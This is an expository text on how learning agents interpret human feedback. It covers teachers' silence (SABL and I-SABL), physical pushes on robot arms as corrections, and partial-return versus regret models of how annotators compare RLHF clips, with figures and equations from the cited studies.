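The researchers sorted the sessions by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the correct moves and to more than half of the wrong ones. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, did the same with paid workers on Mechanical Turk, who taught a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. One person could teach several learners, so these are counts of sessions:

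| Strategy | After a correct move | After a wrong move | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

Hardly anyone taught like the driving instructor, and the number who taught like the dog trainer depended a lot on who the teachers were. One of the dog-training communities focused on positive reinforcement, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use the reward-focused strategy. The paid workers earned a bonus if their learner got 90% of its moves right, which gave them a reason to comment on everything. The researchers also left out paid sessions in which the learner got fewer than half its moves right. Some of those learners ignored silence,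 which made them learn slowly from reward-focused teachers, so the paid column may undercount that strategy.

The learner's appearance made no significant difference. When the dog yelped at each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the yelp, but this difference was not statistically significant.

### What a silence is worth

SABL, short for strategy-aware Bayesian learning, is one of the algorithms that treat feedback as evidence about the right action. Its feedback model has three settings. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the chance that the teacher misjudges a move. She then says nothing with probability $\mu^+$ if she thinks the move was correct and with probability $\mu^-$ if she thinks it was wrong. This gives the chance of silence in each case:

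$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mu^+ + \epsilon\,\mu^-, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \epsilon\,\mu^+ + (1-\epsilon)\,\mu^-$$

Take a teacher who never misjudges a move and stays silent after 10% of correct moves and 90% of wrong ones. If the learner starts with even odds that its move was right, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.1$$

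Swapping the two rates gives 0.9. If she is equally likely to be silent either way, her silence carries no information and the answer stays at 0.5. Errors weaken the evidence a little, so with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the 0.1 becomes 0.14.

The dog has four possible moves, so it would start by giving each a 25% chance of being right. After one silence from the reward-focused teacher, the chance for the move it tried falls to about 4%, and the chance for each of the others rises to 32%. After one silence from a punishment-focused teacher, the chance for the move it tried rises to 75%. The dog therefore learns more from silence that means "right" than from silence that means "wrong", which still leaves three moves to choose from.

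The four categories leave out some of this information. A teacher who is silent after 10% of correct moves and 40% of wrong ones counts as balanced, but if half of all moves are correct, a move she is silent about has only a 20% chance of being correct.

Even an unknown teacher's silence is some evidence about whether a move was right. Suppose every teacher is silent 10% of the time when her strategy calls for a comment and 90% of the time when it calls for silence. If the strategies are as common as in the volunteer sessions, the first silence from an unknown teacher lowers the chance that the move was right from 50% to 19%. With the mix in the paid sessions, the chance falls to 37%.

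### Zero reward or no information

Older learning agents interpreted silence more simply. COBOT, a chat-room agent from 2001, counted it as a reward of zero, and TAMER ignored it. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out that zero is ambiguous, because a learner could repeat an action that earns zero, since that is better than −1, or try other actions that might earn +1.

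For comparison with SABL, the researchers built two simple learners. Both scored a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, started every untried move at 0, and chose the move with the highest average score. One counted each silence as 0 in the average, and the other ignored silences.

With a reward-focused teacher, neither of these learners has a reason to avoid a wrong move. When the dog runs the wrong way, the teacher says nothing, and the move's average is 0 whether the learner counts the silence or skips it.

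Counting silences as zeros makes a difference once a move has earned praise, and it can do harm when praise fades as the learner improves. Suppose the robot at the junction earns one "good" for the second route, then two for the third, followed by eight silences once the third is its habit. The third route now averages 0.2 and the second still averages 1, so the robot goes back to the worse route. If it skipped silences, both routes would average 1.

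A learner that adds up rewards over time should read silence as zero if the teacher punishes mistakes and ignores correct steps, because no loop can then earn a positive total. With a reward-focused teacher, reading silence as zero makes the looping problem worse. In the corridor, backward steps would no longer be penalized, so looping forever would be worth about 4.7 instead of 2.1. For COACH, reading silence as zero is the same as treating it as no information, because feedback of zero leaves the policy unchanged. That suits a teacher who goes quiet because the learner did as well as usual.

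A learner can correctly ignore silences when they are equally common after right and wrong moves, as when a balanced teacher sometimes misses a turn or a teacher has left the room.

In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that skipped silences and 19% for the one that counted them as zeros. It also learned it in significantly fewer moves. But SABL assumed a balanced teacher in that study, so it ignored silence too, and its advantage must come from how it handled the presses. One likely reason is that SABL used only the last press after each move, so a teacher could correct a slip at once, while the other two learners added all the presses together.

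### Working out a teacher's habits

SABL needs the two silence rates as inputs, but designers rarely know them. A second algorithm, I-SABL (the "I" is for "inferring"), estimates them during training. It can do this because it takes the meanings of the explicit signals as given, an assumption that would not hold if the signals were wholly unfamiliar.

Suppose repeated rewards have convinced the dog that it should run up when a rat comes from the top. For earlier rats from the top, it can then count how often the teacher was silent after it ran up and after it ran elsewhere. If she was silent after 2 of 20 correct moves and 9 of 10 wrong ones, then when a rat comes from the left, her silence after the dog's move probably means "wrong" too, even if she has never pressed a key for a rat from that side.

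I-SABL does this for all situations at once, using a standard method called expectation maximisation:

1. It starts with a random guess at the right move in each situation.
2. It considers every pair of silence rates between 0 and 1, and weights each pair by how probable it makes the feedback so far, given the current guess.
3. It uses these weights to score every move in every situation, and the best-scoring moves become the new guess.
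4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The score depends only on how many rewards, punishments and silences the move has received in that situation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,(n_{\text{reward}} - n_{\text{punishment}}) + \beta\, n_{\text{silence}}$$

Up to a common factor, $\alpha$ is $\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, and $\beta$ is the weighted average of the log of $P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) / P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong})$. So $\beta$ is negative for a reward-focused teacher, positive for a punishment-focused one and zero for a balanced one. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a learner that is certain the rates are 10% and 90%, $\alpha$ is 2.9 and $\beta$ is −1.8, so a silence counts about 60% as much as a punishment.

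The second volunteer study compared I-SABL with SABL, which again ignored silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the moves right, and I-SABL was faster only after that. This fits the method, which can infer what silence means only after some moves are well established. This was the only one of these studies to test whether interpreting silence helps with real teachers. Its conditions were favourable, because only four participants had never trained a dog and reward-focused teaching was common. The gain would probably have been smaller among the paid workers, because 86% of their sessions were balanced.

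Loftin and colleagues also simulated teachers on a 15-by-15 grid, where the learner had to work out which of 192 goal-and-obstacle combinations the teacher had in mind. The simulated teachers were silent 10% of the time where they normally commented and 90% where they normally didn't. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the right combination:

| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming reward-focused | SABL, assuming punishment-focused |
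|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Mostly failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Mostly failed | 51 |

This learner took longer to learn when it ignored silence, and it usually failed to learn at all when it interpreted silence as the opposite of what the teacher intended. The simulated teachers followed I-SABL's feedback model, so the results show how well the inference works when its assumptions hold.

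A designer can also tell teachers in advance what silence will mean. Cederborg and colleagues first had volunteers judge two Pac-Man videos without such instructions. They told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that it would take silence as criticism. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same videos, so the researchers could compare the two sets of judgements move by move. On one board, a learner averaged 413 points over its first 1,000 games using the original judgements, 410 using those from people told that silence meant criticism, and 371 using those from people told that it meant approval. With no teacher it averaged 354. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this study that the learner must interpret silence the way the teachers were told it would.

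The instructions may also have changed what silence meant. People in the approval group were told to press "correct" only if they were sure a move was the best, and that they could stay silent if it was reasonably good. Their silence meant "acceptable", but SABL treats every move as either right or wrong.

### A teacher who has looked away

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, observe that methods for learning from a teacher usually assume continuous supervision, which is unlikely over long periods. A teacher who is tired or checking her phone is silent whatever the learner does, and I-SABL can model this silence only through its two silence rates.

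Suppose a balanced teacher's silences carry no information about whether a move was correct. She watches a dog make 40 moves, 20 of them correct, and comments on all but two of the correct moves and two of the wrong ones. Then she answers the phone, and the dog makes 30 more moves without her. Because it has learned a lot by now, 27 of them are correct. Overall she has been silent after 29 of 47 correct moves (62%) and 5 of 23 wrong ones (22%). These rates make her look like a punishment-focused teacher. If correct and wrong moves were equally likely, a learner using these rates would infer from her next silence that the move was correct with probability 74%.

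Real changes of strategy can mislead the learner in a similar way. In the first volunteer study, teachers began 64 sessions with a reward-focused strategy and switched to a balanced one in the second half of 10 of them. One participant had planned to excuse early mistakes, because the dog was new to the task, and to punish later ones.

One fix is for the learner to allow for the chance that the teacher isn't watching. If the reward-focused teacher looks away half the time, she is silent after 55% of correct moves and 95% of wrong ones, and at even odds a silence leaves a 37% chance that the move was right, up from 10%. To find out whether she is watching, the learner could make a move that she usually comments on. With a balanced teacher this could be an obvious mistake, but with a reward-focused teacher it would have to be a move she normally praises. Suppose the learner thinks it equally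 likely that a balanced teacher is watching or not, and she is silent after 10% of mistakes when watching. A mistake that draws no response then makes it 91% likely that she isn't watching. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tested a learner that chose worse actions when its trainer's feedback became less frequent, and Loftin and colleagues cite the work as evidence that mistakes can bring the feedback back. Deliberate mistakes are unsuitable where they would cause damage, such as when a robot is handling wine glasses.

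Asking for feedback is safer than interpreting silence, though it interrupts the teacher. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019), people who had other work to do completed 77.5% more of it with a robot that requested feedback selectively than with an earlier version. The robot received 48.5% less feedback and performed no worse. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the teacher's attention as limited, so its learner asks for help only when progress stalls or reverses. If people comment only when asked, the learner doesn't have to interpret the silences between requests.

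Teachers who don't press a button may respond in other ways. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies how robots learn from people, gives the example of someone putting aside an object that a robot has just handed them, which suggests it was the wrong object at that moment. A learner that could recognise such a response could also detect that the teacher was paying attention.

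### People who rarely comment

In the dog studies, the teacher's main job was to comment. Chatbot users have no such job, and most of their silences may carry very little information. Suppose a user clicks "thumbs up" on 2% of good replies and "thumbs down" on 10% of bad ones. She is then silent after 98% of good replies and 90% of bad ones. If good and bad replies are equally likely, one silence raises the chance that the reply was good from 50% to only 52%. Ten silences in a row about the same kind of reply raise it to only 70%.

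Discarding the silences also causes errors. If this user receives 500 good replies and 500 bad ones, she leaves 10 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, and a developer who took the ratings as a fair sample would conclude that five in six replies were bad. Suppose a second user rates only replies she likes. If the second user asks about cooking and the first asks about tax, the chatbot will seem much better at cooking, even if it is equally good at both. To correct for this, the developer needs to know each user's rating habits.

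Habits of judgement differ between people, but they are hard to see in a single judgement. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision in writing. A classifier correctly identified which annotator had produced a given decision and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. These annotators answered every question and gave their reasons, whereas a chat user who rates one reply in fifty would need 2,500 replies to leave 50 ratings, with no explanations.

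## A push on a robot arm treated as the best path

A push on a robot's arm gives a learner more information than a button press or silence, because it has a place, a direction and a distance. A designer may therefore assume that it directly shows what the person wants. Often the person has only shown something better than what the robot was doing.

Suppose a robot carries a cup across a table at a height of 60 cm. Someone sitting nearby thinks the cup would break if it fell from there, so she pushes the arm down to 40 cm. She would prefer 10 cm, but the arm is stiff, and 40 cm is already much better than 60 cm.

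If the robot treats the push as a disturbance, it gives way and returns to 60 cm when she lets go. If it treats the push as a demonstration of the best path, it carries the cup at 40 cm from then on and never goes lower than she has pushed it.

A robot that takes the push to mean only "lower is better than before" concludes less than one that treats the new path as best, but nothing it concludes is false. Suppose the person minds each centimetre above or below her best height equally. Her push from 60 cm to 40 cm then shows that her best height is below 50 cm. If the robot next tries 25 cm, the middle of the remaining range, and she pushes the arm down to 15 cm, her best height must be below 20 cm. The middle of the range is now 10 cm, lower than she ever pushed the arm.

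This reading is weak because one push does not show how far to lower the cup. Heights of 0 and 45 cm fit the first push as well as 10 cm does, and a robot that followed "lower is better" without a limit would drag the cup along the table.

### One push, two likelihoods

Both readings can use the logistic rule. They differ in what the learner compares the corrected path $\xi_H$ with, which is either every possible path or only the robot's own path $\xi_R$. With $R(\xi)$ for the return of a path, the two likelihoods are:

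$$P(\xi_H \text{ out of all paths}) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_H)}}{\int e^{R(\xi)}\,d\xi}, \qquad P(\xi_H \text{ over } \xi_R) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_H)}}{e^{R(\xi_H)} + e^{R(\xi_R)}}$$

As a numerical example of the difference, suppose the cup can travel at any height from 0 to 100 cm in steps of 10 cm, and a path loses one point for every 10 cm it is from her best height.

| Her best height | Chance of picking 40 cm out of all heights | Chance of preferring 40 cm to 60 cm |
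|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3% | 88% |
| 20 cm | 6% | 88% |
| 30 cm | 17% | 88% |
| 40 cm | 46% | 88% |
| 50 cm | 17% | 50% |
| 60 cm | 6% | 12% |

If all heights start out equally likely, the learner that compares the push with every height considers 40 cm about 18 times as likely as the true height, 10 cm, after one push. If the robot starts at 60 cm again on two more days and she makes the same push each time, that ratio grows to about 6,000. The learner that compares the push only with the robot's own path never makes this mistake, but it can't tell 10 cm from 40 cm however often she repeats the push. To tell them apart, it needs a push from a different starting point.

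*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines the two. Its learner scores a correction above both the stretch of path it replaced and small variations of the correction. For the cup, 40 cm would have to score higher than 60, 38 and 42. One push then gives the robot a place to stop, though in this case the wrong one. If she later pushes the cup from 40 to 20, the learner has to fit a reward that scores 20 above 40 but still scores 40 above 38. The simulated teachers in the paper's experiments gave the best available corrections for their part of the path, and the stronger assumption is correct for such teachers.

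### Slightly better, not best

The idea that a correction is an improvement, but not necessarily the best option, comes from work on search engines. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) give the example of a user who is shown results A, B, C, D and clicks on B and D. She would evidently have preferred the order B, D, A, C, but that is unlikely to be the best possible order. They call learning from such improvements coactive learning.

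They checked the assumption on recorded searches by 16 students. For each question, they put every result the student had clicked at the top of the first list she saw, and five assessors then judged how relevant the results were. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The rest were ties, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The improvements were also reliable when the researchers had secretly reversed the results or swapped the top two.

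Their algorithm describes each result by a list of features $\Phi$ and keeps a weight for each feature. It shows the result with the highest weighted sum, receives an improved one, and adds the difference between the two feature lists to its weights. To say how well this works, they measure what share $\kappa$ of the possible improvement each correction achieves. Moving the cup from 60 to 40 cm when 10 is best covers 20 of 50 cm, so $\kappa$ is 0.4. The average shortfall of what the system shows over $T$ rounds, compared with the best it could have shown, is then at most

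$$\frac{2B\,\lVert w_* \rVert}{\kappa \sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\kappa T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t$$

Here $w_*$ is the person's true weights, $B$ is the greatest length a feature list can have, and $\epsilon_t$ is how far the correction in round $t$ falls below the share $\kappa$. If every correction achieves that share, the second term is zero, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit. The system doesn't need to know $\kappa$. Timid corrections only slow it down. With $\kappa = 0.4$, it needs 6.25 times as many rounds to reach the same limit as it would with perfect corrections. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general.

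The guarantee covers the quality of what the system shows, not whether the weights are right. It also assumes that the teacher keeps correcting. If she stops once the cup is at 20 cm, each later round has an $\epsilon_t$ of $\kappa$ times the remaining 10 cm, so the second term approaches 10 cm and the robot may stay at 20 cm permanently.

*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who can make only small, local improvements, and measured success by how much work the expert had to do. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applied it to robot arm paths. In that paper, the teacher's path has to be better only on average, so some of her corrections can make the path worse.

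### From a push to new weights

These systems improved their next attempt, but in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues had a robot change its behaviour during the same task in which the person pushed it. Robots that work near people commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring. It yields to a push and then returns to its planned path, so a person who wants the robot to carry a cup lower has to hold the arm down the whole way. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes the method more fully.

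The reward is a weighted sum of features such as path length, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. The robot knows the features but not the weights $w$. While someone is pushing, it repeats these steps:

1. It plans the path $\xi_R$ with the highest return under its current weights and follows it like a spring.
2. It turns the push into a whole path that the person might want, by bending its own: $\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U$. Here $U$ holds the force at the moment of the push and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $A$ ties each point to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly and its ends stay fixed, and $\mu$ sets the size of the bend.
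3. It adds up each feature along both paths and moves the weights by the difference: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)]$.

If the bent path is closer to the table, the weight on being close to the table goes up. The robot then replans the whole path, so it also stays low over a second table that nobody has pushed it towards.

The update is nearly the same as the one in coactive learning, but Losey and colleagues reach it from the other likelihood. They begin by comparing the bent path with all paths, and subtract a penalty for the effort of pushing:

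$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, w) = \frac{e^{R(\xi_H) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2}}{\int e^{R(\xi) - \lambda \lVert \xi - \xi_R \rVert^2}\, d\xi}$$

With the penalty, 40 cm may not be her best height, only the point where pushing further isn't worth the effort. If her dislike of a height grows with the square of its distance from the best one, a push from 60 to 40 cm implies a best height of 40 − 20λ. That is 40 cm if she doesn't mind the effort (λ = 0), 10 cm if λ is 1.5 and the table top if λ is 2. A learner could therefore work out her best height from one push, provided it knew how much she minds the effort and that nothing else, such as the length of her arm, had stopped her at 40 cm.

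The robot can't compute the integral over all paths fast enough to respond to a push. Losey and colleagues therefore approximate it as if its peak lay at the robot's own path, which leaves

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, w) \approx e^{R(\xi_H) - R(\xi_R) - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2}$$

The effort term doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out of the learning. That leaves how much better the bent path is than the robot's own, and a preference for weights close to the old ones. The step size $\alpha$ sets the strength of that preference.

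The learning rate $\alpha$ determines where the cup goes after a single update. Suppose the robot carries the cup 60 cm above a table. It gains $w$ points for each 10 cm step it lowers the cup, and loses half the square of the number of steps because the path gets longer, so its best drop is $w$ steps. The person's true $w$ is 5, so she wants the cup 50 cm lower, at 10 cm. The robot starts at $w = 0$, she pushes it down two steps, and the update adds $2\alpha$ to $w$. With $\alpha = 1$, the cup settles at 40 cm, exactly as if the robot had taken the push for the best path. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it rises to 50 cm, and with $\alpha = 2.5$, it happens to reach the 10 cm she wants. With $\alpha = 4$, the robot tries to carry the cup 20 cm below the table top.

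In practice, she can steer the robot because it updates many times during one push, and she feels the arm resist as long as its plan differs from where she is holding it. Losey and colleagues kept this resistance on purpose, because without it she couldn't tell whether the robot still needed correcting. The robot therefore learns where to stop from when she stops pushing, rather than from the direction of the push.

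They also simulated a robot that adopted the bent path without learning any weights. Each push changed its path only locally, while the robot that learned weights kept clear of a laptop without further help after four corrections.

### What happened with real people

Ten people with technical backgrounds used the method on a robot arm with seven joints. The robot carried a cup at a tilt in one task, too high in another, and over a laptop in the third. The researchers chose the correct behaviour, showed it to the participants and asked them to get the robot to do it with as little pushing as possible. Everyone did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control.

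With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time in contact, and the path came closer to the one they had been shown (p < 0.0001 for each). Their ratings went the same way, except on predictability:

| Rating from 1 to 7, higher is better | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.3 | 5.1 |
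| The robot worked with me | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| The robot's response was easy to anticipate | 4.9 | 4.7 |

This is good evidence that pushes carry information a robot should use. But the study didn't test which interpretation of a push is right, because it didn't include a robot that treated the push as the best path. Each task also had only one unknown weight, so the robot never had to work out which weight a push was meant to correct.

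### Changes the person didn't mean to make

An arm with seven joints is hard to push in exactly one way. Someone who pushes the cup down may also tilt it, and the robot would then learn from the update above that she likes tilted cups. She has to notice this and push the cup upright again.

Losey and colleagues tried a simple fix in which the robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. If a push changes the cup's height feature by 0.3 and its tilt feature by 0.1, the robot updates only the height weight. In simulation, a clumsy teacher who tended to pull the cup towards herself corrected this robot at an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 for a robot that updated every weight.

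Twelve people then taught both versions. When height and tilt both started wrong, the one-feature robot ended with weights closer to the right ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, it kept the tilt closer to correct but learned the height less well (p < 0.001). Perhaps some pushes meant for height tilted the cup even more, so the rule would have discarded the height correction. In both tasks, the one-feature robot's weights moved in the wrong direction less often, and participants said they had less to undo. But they didn't push it for less time or with less force, and the cup's actual path was about equally good overall with either version. The participants knew which version they were teaching and how it worked, so some may have adapted their pushes to it.

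### Corrections that make sense only together

Learning one feature at a time also fails when a person has to make one thing worse to fix another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet patch on the table. The person wants the bag on the other side, without the arms squeezing or stretching it, but she can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves one arm the right way but squeezes the bag, and her second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A learner that interprets the first push by itself infers that she doesn't mind a squashed bag.

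A learner that waits and judges only the final path can't help during the task, and that path may still contain stretches where the bag was squeezed because the person couldn't be in two places at once.

Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of pushes instead. For each candidate set of weights, they add up the return of the path after every push, with later pushes counting more, and subtract the effort. They then compare this score with the best that any sequence of the same number of pushes could have reached under those weights. This assumes that the person did nearly as well as she could with that many successive pushes. Finding the best sequence is slow, so the robot computes it beforehand for each candidate.

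Nine people corrected the two arms in five attempts each. The robot had to say which of three candidate sets of weights they had been asked to convey:

| How the learner read the pushes | Correct |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
| Final path only | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

Guessing would have scored 33%, so reading the pushes separately didn't help here. The researchers had listed only three candidates and included the right answer. The advantage of reading the pushes as a sequence also depends on the task. In an online test with 15 people and simulated robots, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but clearly less informative when there were two.

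### A push about something the robot doesn't represent

Suppose the robot's only features are height and path length, and the person pushes the arm sideways because it is about to cross her laptop. The push also lowers the arm 5 cm. The robot has no feature for laptops, so it infers that she wants the arm lower and crosses the laptop again, this time closer to the keys. She pushes again, and the weight on height grows again. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because height is the only candidate.

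Losey and colleagues assume that the robot has all the features it needs, and their tasks used two or three easily understood features. The coactive guarantee depends on the same assumption. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) tries to relax it by letting the user criticise an example as well as improve it, so that the learner can add features it lacked.

Mehta and Losey measured the damage with ten simulated teachers, who each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. Each task combined reaching a goal with one other aim, such as staying low or avoiding a laptop. A coactive learner given only the goal feature treated every correction as being about the goal. Mehta and Losey's own learner, a neural network that maps situations directly to rewards, did better at avoiding the laptop and keeping a cup upright. On staying low, the difference was not significant (p = 0.074). When the robot had all the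 features, the coactive learner matched the network on two tasks and beat it on keeping the cup upright, since it started with the right short list of features and had much less to learn.

A robot can also check whether its features are adequate. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) describes work by Bobu and others in which the robot estimates how confident it can be that its current model explains a correction. If no weighting of height and path length would make sense of a sideways push, the robot has a reason to leave the weights unchanged or to ask the person about it.

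### Newer clues about where to stop

Wang uses as evidence the robot's behaviour before the push, which the person watched without interfering. The learner still assumes that the corrected path is better than the one the robot had planned, but not that it is the best. It also compares moments before the push with each other, on the hypothesis that the robot's behaviour looked worse and worse to the person until she stepped in.

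For the cup, this could provide information that the push doesn't. If the robot had lifted the cup steadily from 10 cm to 60 cm before she intervened, the hypothesis implies that she liked 10 cm better than 20 and 20 better than 30. Her best height would be below 15 cm, even though she pushed the cup no lower than 40. If she wanted the cup at 30 cm, this conclusion would be wrong, because lifting it from 10 to 30 cm was an improvement. Wang therefore also tests a version in which the person's opinion rises to a peak and then falls, and the learner has to estimate when the peak came.

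The data were 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the corrected path with the planned one worked particularly well for inferring which goal the person had in mind, while comparisons from before the push predicted corrections well. Combining the two did well at both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Neither test directly measures whether the learner found the person's true preferences, which nobody can observe.

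*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) infers even less from the push. Its robot uses human corrections to decide which kinds of adjustment to explore, then learns the size of the adjustment from a task reward it collects itself. After her push, this robot would try other heights and use the reward to choose among them. That works if the robot can measure success, such as whether a part fits into a slot. For a preference like the height of a cup, the person is the only source of the reward, so the robot would still have to learn from her how far to adjust it.

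## Comparisons of short clips treated as sums of reward

In RLHF, annotators usually look at two stored pieces of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. Unlike someone correcting a robot by pushing it, they don't have to be there when the behaviour happens. Researchers often show them short clips instead of whole runs. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) argue in *SP3O* that clips are easier to judge, and that many answers about short clips carry more information than a few answers about long ones.

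A clip leaves out what happened next, so the learner needs an assumption about how annotators deal with that. The usual one is that they ignore it and prefer the clip with the larger partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. The learner then applies the logistic rule, with $\beta$ set to 1, to the difference between the two partial returns. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularizing the partial-return assumption.

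### Two clips with the same sum

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, cast doubt on this reading with an example task in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so annotators who compared them by summed reward would choose at random. But nearly anyone would pick the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

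Knox and colleagues propose that annotators compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. For a clip $\sigma$, it is the negated sum of the optimal advantages:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ are the value, Q-value and advantage under the best policy. Write $r(\sigma)$ for the clip's partial return. If nothing in the task happens by chance, the values in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

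$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[r(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

Suppose both clips start three steps from the goal, where the best possible return is −3. The first clip takes two steps towards the goal, for a return of −2, and leaves one more step, so the total is −3 and the regret is 0. The second takes two steps away, also for a return of −2, and leaves five more steps, so the total is −7 and the regret is 4. If the logistic rule uses negated regret instead of partial return, it gives a 98% chance that an annotator picks the first clip.

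Their other example is a car speeding towards a brick wall. One clip ends just before the car crashes. The other starts with the car about to crash, but it escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within the clips, so the first clip has the larger partial return, but it also has the larger regret.

The two readings agree when both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Otherwise, annotators need to do more under the regret reading. They have to recognise good decisions, which is harder in fields they know little about, and ignore luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on the interface and their training, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores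 training them.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues call one of these models identifiable if a learner could always work out the best policies from unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, made by annotators who follow the model exactly. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is among the best available, so the learner can tell from the top-ranked clips which actions are best in each state.

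They also prove that the partial return model fails this test in several kinds of task:

- **Gambles, if annotators never err.** An agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth +0.5 on average, so it is the right choice. With a prize of 9 it would be worth −0.5. Annotators who compare sums rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so their answers can't show which action is better.
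- **Tasks that can end sooner or later.** Adding a constant to every reward raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it changes no answer. But it can change the best policy. If each step earns +1 instead of −1, the agent should never reach the goal.
- **Clips of a single step.** The discount factor has no effect on a one-step sum, so the answers can't reveal how much the person cares about the future.

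These results describe how informative people's answers would be if they followed each model, not whether people actually follow the models. In the gamble with a prize of 11, an annotator who follows the regret model prefers a clip of the agent gambling and losing 10 to a clip of it playing safe. Few real annotators seem likely to share that preference.

### Which reading fits real answers

To find out how people compare clips, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep loses 50, and both end the game. Each move loses 1 on white road and 2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. The researchers explained the rewards as amounts of money and had participants play some rounds. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had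 misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

The researchers designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot and the best route hard to find. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise the best behaviour. They also collected a second batch of answers only to help the partial return model, because a learner using that model on the first batch had done worse than a van moving at random.

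The regret model still predicted people's answers better. The table shows each model's average loss on answers it had not seen during fitting, and roughly what probability that loss corresponds to for the answer people actually gave:

| Feedback model | Loss | Probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret captured nearly twice as much of the pattern in people's choices as partial return did, but neither model predicts individual answers well. A separate check supports the idea that people consider more than the sum of rewards. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

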